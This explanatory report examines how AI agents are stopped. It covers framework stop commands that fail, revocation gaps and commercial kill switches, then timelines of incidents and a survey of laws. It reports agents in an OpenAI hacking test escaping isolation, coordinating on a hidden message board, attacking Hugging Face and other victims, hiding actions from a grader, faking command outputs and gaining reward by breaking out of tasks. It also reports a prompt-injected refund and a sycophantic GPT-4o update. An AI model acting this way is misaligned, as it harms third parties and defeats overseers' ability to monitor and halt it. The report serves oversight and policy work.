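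A permission service can also return wrong answers while it is running. On 2 October 2025, a mistake during an internal data update at OpenAI gave all its business and education customers permissions that were too restrictive. OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* lists features that became unavailable and others that were enabled even though customers had turned them off. Most users lost features for over two hours. Service then returned gradually as OpenAI cleared its caches, which slowed the repair just as they slow a revocation. Neither failing open nor failing closed would have helped, because the engines and gateways that check permissions can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one.

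### Stop commands that do not fully stop

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a library of ready-made code that runs the model and its tools in a loop. Frameworks offer commands to pause, cancel or time out an agent, and an operator who uses one probably assumes that nothing more will happen.

Khan tested this assumption on the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, and on LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. He wrote very small programs with no AI model in them, so that any failure had to come from the framework. Each program included a tool that wrote to a log at the point where a real action, such as sending an email, would become irreversible. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each test.

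| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Pause for a person's approval while another action runs in parallel | The other action took effect during the pause in all five frameworks that have an approval step; CrewAI has none before the action |
| Cancel a run while a tool works on a separate thread | The action took effect after the cancellation in all five Python frameworks |
| Let a deadline pass while a tool is working | The action took effect after the reported time-out in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework; CrewAI reported the time-out only after the action had taken effect |
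| Resume after approval | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action they had already performed; the frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI did not |

A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. Cancelling the main program makes it stop waiting for the thread, but the thread still runs to the end. Python can interrupt some tools written in another style, and the three frameworks that Khan tested with such tools cancelled them properly. The JavaScript version of LangGraph did not. An operator who presses the stop button may therefore stop a tool or only appear to, depending on how the tool was written.

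The result for approvals is more serious, because a person's refusal can come too late through no fault of their own. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens, and found that the pause for approval blocks later steps but not actions in the same step as the request. All 577 actions scheduled in that step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

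How often this fault matters depends on how often a model requests a sensitive action and a harmless one together. On ten tasks Khan wrote to give models the chance, GPT-4o did so 14 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time. When he connected live models to an unmodified framework, actions escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a set of more natural customer service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

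An attacker can make an agent act before an operator can stop it. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund together with harmless lookups 95 times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In all 121 runs where a model followed the instruction, the refund went through before anyone could reject it, so the stop failed against a hijacked agent, the case where an operator most needs it.

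Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must release each action before it takes effect. Once the operator cancels a run, the gate rejects all further requests from it. In the same refund test, nothing got past the gate in 400 runs, and the check added about a millisecond to each action. Khan designed both the gate and its tests. The gate controls only the actions that pass through it. He used operating system rules to block tools from all network connections except to the gate, but those rules don't cover files or memory that a tool shares with other programs.

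The gaps he found partly reflect what developers have chosen to build. *Airlock* lists CrewAI as having no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, can cancel some tools, but others run to the end, and it finishes handling the current message. A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together, can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel them all. According to its documentation, cancellation is attempted "but success is not guaranteed".

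*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what a complete stop would involve. After the program accepts a stop, no tool should start, no request should go to the model, and any helper agents should stop too. The program should also withdraw open requests for approval, since a person might otherwise approve one an hour later. It should then give the model an accurate record of which actions never ran and which were left unfinished, so that the agent doesn't repeat or skip work if it resumes. The program that accompanies the paper passes tests of everything except this record and a clean exit. One of its stop tests also failed once in ten grouped runs, and no one found the cause. A firm that tests its kill switch only once could easily miss a fault this rare.

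The same paper describes a program that receives a stop order while waiting to retry a failed request and treats the order as another failure. Programs commonly retry after a failure, so the program could then take the action the order should have prevented.

### Work that outlives the agent

A job that an agent has scheduled for tomorrow may keep its permissions after the agent loses its own, and so may a sub-agent with its own credentials.

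Suppose an agent receives a 60-minute token at noon and the operator revokes it a moment later. If the service that issues credentials to sub-agents checks only that the parent's token hasn't expired, the agent can obtain a new 60-minute credential for a sub-agent just before 1 p.m. That credential works until almost 2 p.m., and the sub-agent can use it to obtain another for a sub-agent of its own. Each level of delegation can add almost an hour before the revocation takes full effect. The issuer can prevent this by giving each sub-agent's credential the same expiry time as its parent's, so they all expire at 1 p.m.

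Cancelling everything below the revoked agent would be faster, but it can stop legitimate work. A sales agent and a finance agent may both use the same translation agent. If the sales agent is compromised, deleting the translation agent interrupts the finance team, but leaving it running may let it finish a job from the sales agent. To avoid interrupting finance, *VERA* revokes a single link between two agents. The translation agent loses the permission that came from sales but keeps working as long as it has an independent permission from finance.

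Zhu and Wang address jobs that are already in transit. They trace every permission back to its *root*, the original grant of authority, for example by the person who started the task. Each root has a version number. The operator revokes a root by advancing its number, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old one. Every service that can carry out the agent's actions then installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any action relying on the old number. The services also report which jobs they accepted before the fence and which messages they passed to one another, because a message can be travelling between two services while both their queues are empty.

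The protocol returns one of three results to the operator: the revoked authority can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. If a service doesn't reply, the protocol returns the third result and never counts silence as success. Shared agents may continue only after switching explicitly to a permission that doesn't come from the revoked root.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that revoked the root without installing fences. Two runs with both measures blocked it, as did one with a system restart and one with a leftover process. All 17 test runs gave the expected outcome, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The tests involved no real outside services, so they support the protocol's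 logic but provide little evidence about whether companies would adopt it. A fence needs the cooperation of the service that installs it, so until payment processors and cloud companies offer one, operators will often have no way to tell whether a widely connected agent has fully stopped.

In the meantime, it can help to shut the agent down in the right order. With A2A, the operator has to list the outstanding tasks and cancel each one. Killing the agent's process first may destroy the only convenient record of what it sent and where. It is safer to block new actions at the gateway, copy the list of outstanding tasks, ask the other services to cancel them, and end the process last. If the agent is destroying files on its own machine, the operator has to end the process immediately and reconstruct the list from network logs afterwards.

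### What commercial switches reach

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have developed kill switches. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes two Nvidia products, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes. Restarting a sandbox gives it new credentials and invalidates the old ones, and deleting the sandbox prevents a frozen agent from resuming. Sentry is a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its boundary.

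| Product | What it cuts | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Okta's switch for AI agents | The agent's ability to obtain new tokens | Existing tokens, until they expire or an administrator revokes them |
| JetStream's shutdown of single agents | The access rights it manages for that agent | Passwords that the agent obtained elsewhere |
| CrowdStrike's kill switch | The agent, its ability to restart and its network access | Jobs that other services have already accepted |
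| Nvidia OpenShell | The sandbox and the credentials issued to it | Remote jobs, and credentials from other issuers |
| Nvidia Sentry | An agent that tries to cross its boundary | Misuse of tools and connections that the boundary allows |

Okta's own support page documents the gap in its product, and the other gaps follow from where each product acts. Sentry's milliseconds and Control Room's 35 seconds aren't directly comparable, because Sentry reacts to a single kind of event on one machine, while Control Room has to reach every engine that might serve a job. Neither figure measures how long an agent's last database export will run. A firm comparing products should ask each vendor how long a permission can keep working after it is withdrawn, and should measure for itself how long its agents' longest possible action takes.

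## How long real stops have taken

Published timelines of real incidents run from 45 minutes to several weeks, although vendors quote the speed of their switches in seconds. The main problem was often that the system stayed on after someone had a warning, and seldom that the switch was slow.

### Knight Capital

The earliest precisely timed case comes from stock trading. On 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update, the automated order router of the US firm Knight Capital traded out of control for 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), while handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports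 losses of more than $460 million, which pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. That averages about $10 million a minute, although the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails reporting an error in the router. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. While attempting a repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures to guide staff through such an incident.

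Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system, although the earlier cost comparison favours stopping first. A fixed limit would have suited this failure, because a router that has sent many thousands of orders to fill 212 has plainly gone wrong, and nobody needs to know why before switching it off. The law firm WilmerHale similarly advised in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that trading firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), about as much as the router lost every 70 seconds on average.

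### Five warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has the most detailed public timeline of any stop involving AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could hack. The research model did most of the damage. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

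OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the times of many events to the minute, in UTC. OpenAI had five warnings before it permanently stopped anything.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident don't learn what it means |
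| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents have overloaded a shared software service, and responders find that they also control it | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
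| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detects unusual activity on internal accounts | Responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |

The time to stop depends on which act counts as the first harmful one. The first stops came on 19 July. Agents had used other people's leaked credentials to write files to Hugging Face on 26 May, about 54 days earlier, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared software service on 26 June, about 23 days before the first stops. They broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, on 9 July, about 10 days before the stops, and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, about 8.5 days before.

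The second warning is the hardest to explain as a failure of detection, because it came no more than about a day after the agents had taken over the service, and the responders understood much of what they saw. They worked out that agents were using the service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network, but still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI does not say why. A likely reason is that the run was a hacking test, so staff expected alarming logs. The agents kept their access for about another week, until their own traffic crashed the service.

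The response on 5 July was much faster. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They also revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. But they treated the problem as a software fault, and the same research model went back to work two days later. METR dates the first new agent to about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

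### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehaviour contributed to the incident. When the July responders rebuilt the service, their leaders did not realise that agents had been talking to one another. One team had noticed this in May, and the on-call staff who investigated the June alert also knew. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board, which may have made the problem look solved.

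Part of the difficulty was deciding which team should handle the problem. Scanning a network looks like a matter for the security team, while ignoring instructions looks like one for alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend. OpenAI's technical report says this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit either category. A security engineer can fix the vulnerability that an agent used and consider the case closed without asking whether the agent will look for another.

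OpenAI's two documents, published on the same day, differ on how much blame the delay deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to "could have". The objection is fair for the June alert, since staff had the relevant facts and made the wrong choice, but weaker for May, when a single team had seen a few odd episodes.

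The delay also did harm beyond the stolen files. OpenAI was training its research model in May and June, while agents had access to the message board and the internet. It later found that agents had at times gained rewards by breaking out of their tasks, and that more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. Leaving an agent running allows more harmful actions, and during training it can also teach the model to repeat them. A stop in late May might therefore have changed the model that OpenAI tested in July.

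### What an earlier stop would have saved

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts used to calculate the last column.

| Day in July | Actions | Share of all actions still to come at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 79 per cent |
| 10 | 1,135 | 72 per cent |
| 11 | 7,677 | 29 per cent |
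| 12 | 3,892 | 6 per cent |
| 13 | 1,130 | none |

A stop at midnight on 10 July would have prevented 72 per cent of the agents' actions, and a stop 24 hours later only 29 per cent. These figures count a harmless look-up the same as a theft, so they understate the harm that the later stop would have failed to prevent. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

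Even the slowest committee in the earlier example could have protected Hugging Face if the alarm had come early enough. If an alarm had gone off when the agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, its 18-hour procedure would have stopped them just after 18:00 that day, about 14 hours before the break-in at Modal's customer and more than two days before the one at Hugging Face. If the alarm had come only with the first extraction from Hugging Face, the same procedure would have ended at 22:38 on 11 July, when the agents were already running commands on the company's servers and had taken a key to its private network. A 2.5-hour procedure after the same alarm would have finished nine hours before they ran their first command there.

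The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, when the company, not OpenAI, cut off the remaining agents' access. This was six days before OpenAI's alert. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably killed them, since none had discussed running out of time.

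These two events allow a comparison of two ways to stop a group of agents. After most of the coordinators were removed, activity fell to about half of the previous day's level, but the remaining agents collected database passwords and downloaded private source code. Their access to Hugging Face ended only when the company cancelled the credentials and connections they all depended on. The comparison is imperfect because the agents were also running out of useful things to find. But it fits the earlier evidence from computer worms that blocking something shared works better than removing infected machines one at a time.

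### From the alert to the last copy

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It concerned a new intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's systems happened in that gap. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The agents took full control of a host machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stops, an agent completed its assigned task. The 2.5-hour committee procedure would have ended at 14:33, ten minutes before the agents read the secrets. A 30-minute deadline would have expired about two hours before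 they read them.

Agents running on a different model later found keys left behind by the agents that began the intrusion, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent on 13 July would have left those keys in place, where a later agent could have found them.

The full shutdown took much longer than the first stops suggest. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. At 00:55, they deleted the administrator account that an agent had created the previous afternoon, eight hours earlier. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the model and of others derived from it, and on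 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been handling a little traffic. OpenAI describes no harm by this version. The last stop came nearly ten days after the first, and six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

OpenAI was faster to warn its victim, Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. The companies had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking only about the safety of its own data.

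### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

METR and Redwood's investigation can't confirm OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and plans for improvement, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. METR also reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements.

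METR's findings make it plausible that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have found something, because the reasoning contained plenty of evidence. The agents often wrote that they were attacking outsiders and exceeding their task, and they kept going because they thought it would help the group. They tried to hide their actions from the program they believed would mark their work, but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

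METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and it found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving an innocent description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. OpenAI's monitors also use AI and may have the same weakness, though OpenAI has tuned them for this work and METR had only days to adjust its prompts.

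The two reports also appear to conflict about whether the records are reliable. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. METR found at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of those it reviewed, in which agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. All the fakes were small tests and easy to spot. A monitor would probably have noticed the preparations, but the finding weakens any estimate that relies on the logs being complete.

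The estimate also leaves out the first outside victim, a Modal customer whose application the agents broke into 44 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. An alarm about 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, the figure in one press account, would have come about 14 hours too late for that customer. OpenAI's phrase "more than a day" could also mean an earlier alarm.

The security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who investigated it let the run continue. The 30-minute rule might not have changed their decision, because they could have attributed the alarm to the hacking test.

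### The training run of 20 September

Two months later, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run stopped two and a half hours after that.

| Stage | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful act to alert | up to 15 min | 9 per cent |
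| Alert to human review | 3 min | 2 per cent |
| Review to stop | 2 h 30 min | 89 per cent |

Detection took minutes, down from days in July, but the delay after the alert had fallen only from about five and a half hours to two and a half. If the alert had the highest grade, the 30-minute rule required responders to clear it or pause the run within 45 minutes of the first harmful act. The run continued for about two hours past that deadline.

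Press accounts disagree about whether an automatic stop failed or staff were confused about what to do. OpenAI needs better enforcement and more frequent tests if the software didn't carry out a stop order it received, but a faster switch would not have helped if staff didn't know who should give the order.

In August, OpenAI's technical report had described a partial safeguard the company was building, software that would end an evaluation if the people it paged didn't respond within a short time. That design would not have helped in September even if it had covered training runs, because somebody did respond, after three minutes. To catch this kind of delay, the timer has to keep running after someone opens the alert, until a reviewer either clears it or stops the run.

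The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on weekends. Four dates are too few to show a pattern, but a company that tests its stop procedure only during office hours will not have tested it at the times when OpenAI has had to use one.

### The Medicare portal

Detection took by far the longest in a case involving a web portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The activity by OpenAI's agents dates from 18 June 2026. OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the government on 10 September, another 30 days later.

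After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour, which may be how the Medicare case was discovered. Such a search can find harm that nobody noticed at the time, but usually too late to stop it. The agents in the July tests ran for days at most, so by August there were probably none left to switch off.

The 30 days before OpenAI told the government therefore did not affect the time to stop, but they could still have added to the harm. Operators have no reason to check their logs or replace their passwords until they know that an agent has been in their system. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI on the day that OpenAI found its credentials. A company that plans only for stopping its own agents may leave notification to lawyers and executives, who have no deadline comparable to the 30-minute rule.

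### Two released models

When the fault lies in a model that millions of people use, there is no single event, such as the theft of a file, from which to time the response. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The update flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed doubts or anger that a careful adviser would have questioned. OpenAI said on 2 May that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests and a small user trial looked good.

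By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The stop took about five days from first release to full rollback, including roughly three days to detect the problem. OpenAI made the decision itself and did not name who gave the order. Users lost the improvements in the update but kept a working service throughout. Because a tested older model was ready, OpenAI had little reason to wait for a complete explanation.

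In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 for foreign nationals. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but carried it out, and American customers lost access too. The model stayed unavailable for 19 days.

The time to stop can't be calculated for Fable 5 as it was for the other cases, because the two sides never agreed that any harm had occurred. The 19 days measure the disruption caused by the stop. Customers could move to Anthropic's other models, but unlike ChatGPT's users, who could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, they had no earlier version of Fable 5 to fall back on.

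### How far these cases can be trusted

Most of the timings come from the companies whose systems failed. OpenAI is the only source of those for the Hugging Face incident, the September training run, the Medicare portal and GPT-4o. The SEC's order on Knight is the strongest source because a regulator investigated the case, although the firm settled. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. On the day the reports appeared, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

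The cases are also few, and they are public because something went wrong. A company that stops an agent after two minutes has no incident to report, so typical stops may be faster than these. The table also omits cases that nobody has detected, whose delays are longer than any listed. An average of these times would therefore mean very little.

The order of the stages is more informative than their length, but it too depends on the start date. OpenAI's main failure was in detection if we count from the breach of Hugging Face on 11 July, but in decision if we count from 26 May, because staff saw the agents' behaviour almost at once and nobody with enough authority acted on it. The table shows both counts.

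| Case | First harm to warning | Warning to stop | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Warning came 89 min before the harm | 2 h 14 min, including 45 min of trading | Decision |
| OpenAI's agents, from 26 May 2026 | Days at most | About 54 days | Decision |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | 8 days 7 h | 5 h 34 min to the first stops | Detection |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Up to 15 min | 2 h 33 min | Decision or enforcement, depending on the disputed cause |
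| Medicare portal, 2026 | 54 days | Probably nothing left to stop | Detection |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About 3 days | About 2 days | Detection |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | No agreed harm | No comparable figure | None measurable |

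## What laws and official guidance require

A government ordered only one of the stops described so far, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In every other case, a company decided whether to act. A law can change this by requiring companies to build a way to stop their systems, requiring them to use it in certain circumstances, or letting an official order a stop.

The power to issue an order works poorly if nobody has been required to build the means to carry it out, as Anthropic's inability to identify its foreign users showed. People may also fail to use an existing stop mechanism. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them was free to do so, and he died ten days later.

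Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

He also had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible and the harm was economic, informational or societal, usually nobody had the legal or institutional authority to order it. For physical harms and incidents with agents, the technical means were usually missing. If that is right, a duty to build in a way to stop the system would do more to limit harm from agents than a power to order a stop. But the finding is tentative,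 because even people who know a case find it hard to judge whether the system could have been stopped.

Bills before the US Congress would impose duties, grant powers, or do both. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do both. The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act would impose only the duty and leave the switch with the company, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give a power to the commerce secretary, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

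| Instrument | Duty on companies | Power to order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Build a stop into high-risk systems | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 26 | Correct, disable or suspend a faulty high-risk system | None | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | None | European Commission, over general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
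| US export controls | None | Commerce Department, over access by foreign nationals | Used against two models in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to stop the largest systems | Department of Homeland Security | Bill in committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Build a stop into advanced models | None | Bill, blocked from fast-track passage |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and assessments | Commerce secretary, over development | Bill, under revision |
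| NIST framework, Manage 2.4 | Have a way to deactivate systems and assign responsibility for it | None | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Don't develop or deploy models whose risks exceed set limits | None | Voluntary |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its requirements for stopping AI systems to *high-risk* systems, which it defines mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. An agent that writes software or orders office supplies usually falls outside this category.

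Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the firm that deploys the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how quickly the system must halt or what counts as a safe state. Even if an agent halts when told to, the firm may pay a supplier twice if the agent stops after making the payment but before recording it.

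A provider with reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's requirements must also immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20). A deployer with reason to consider that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend that use, and must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay (Article 26). Because "reason to consider" is a low threshold, a firm can act before it finishes investigating, as recommended earlier for cases where a pause does little harm.

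Under the Act, *withdrawing* a system only prevents further supply, so a provider that merely withdrew a compromised system would leave every running copy in place. To take the system out of service for customers who already have it, the provider would have to *recall* it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so the stop button is not yet compulsory in Europe. The EU has postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

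The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can evaluate the model and open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it does not have to finish within days. The process therefore suits a model that proves dangerous over months of use, but it would do little to stop an agent that is already copying files. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release, so Article 93 probably does not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

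Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of "intelligent information services." Perez cites this law and the EU's stop button as evidence that lawmakers still think stopping a system depends on having the right device.

### American law as it stands

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. Perez writes that an executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced models and agents but does not specify who may halt such a system, and that it expressly does not authorise mandatory approval before release.

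A week after that order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two models. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. According to a press report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The government can evidently act fast once it has decided, but export controls regulate access by foreigners, so they offer no obvious way to stop an American company's agent that is attacking other American companies.

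The government also influences releases without issuing orders. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the administration's request, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

State laws on AI mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. A later California executive order addresses emergency shutoffs. A governor's order directs state agencies, so a general shutdown requirement for developers would still need a statute.

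California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. A judgment could establish what care a developer owes, though probably years after the events.

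The same paper argues that ordinary law already requires companies to be able to revoke their agents. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it would prevent. Published incidents have made it foreseeable that an agent may exceed its instructions and do something irreversible, so a director could not responsibly deploy one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. None of the court rulings the paper cites applies this reasoning to a missing kill switch. If a court did apply it, the resulting duty would cover far more companies than any of the bills in Congress, but each company would learn exactly what the duty required only after being sued.

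### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. It covers a company only if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an interface or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

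The revenue test, read literally, exempts the newest models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted against it. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this exemption in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop the model producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing these rules, it would have to consider a graduated framework of "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. These measures range from slowing a system to moving dependent work onto a backup or an earlier version. The bill requires the department only to consider the framework, so the final rule could leave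 it out.

The bill does not require a company to *use* its switch on its own initiative. A developer could apparently know about an incident, leave the system running and still comply by reporting it within 15 days.

The department can order a stop once it determines, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

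- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

All but the second can occur before anyone is hurt, so the department could sometimes act before then, even though the power is worded in the past tense. But the department has to find out first. A company would have 15 days to report actions like those recorded against Hugging Face, which lasted five days. The bill also sets no deadline for the stop itself. The company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order, and the department must then check by audit or inspection.

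The bill's emergency power probably wouldn't have applied to either of the two episodes its sponsors cited in support of it. The definition of a covered incident excludes red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and "other structured testing", so Tom's Hardware noted that an identical attack on Hugging Face wouldn't appear to trigger the power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the attack wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But OpenAI could plausibly answer that it was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

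The second episode was the action against Anthropic over the bypass of Fable's safeguards. All four kinds of incident concern what the system itself does, so a case in which a person successfully tricks the system is hard to fit into any of them.

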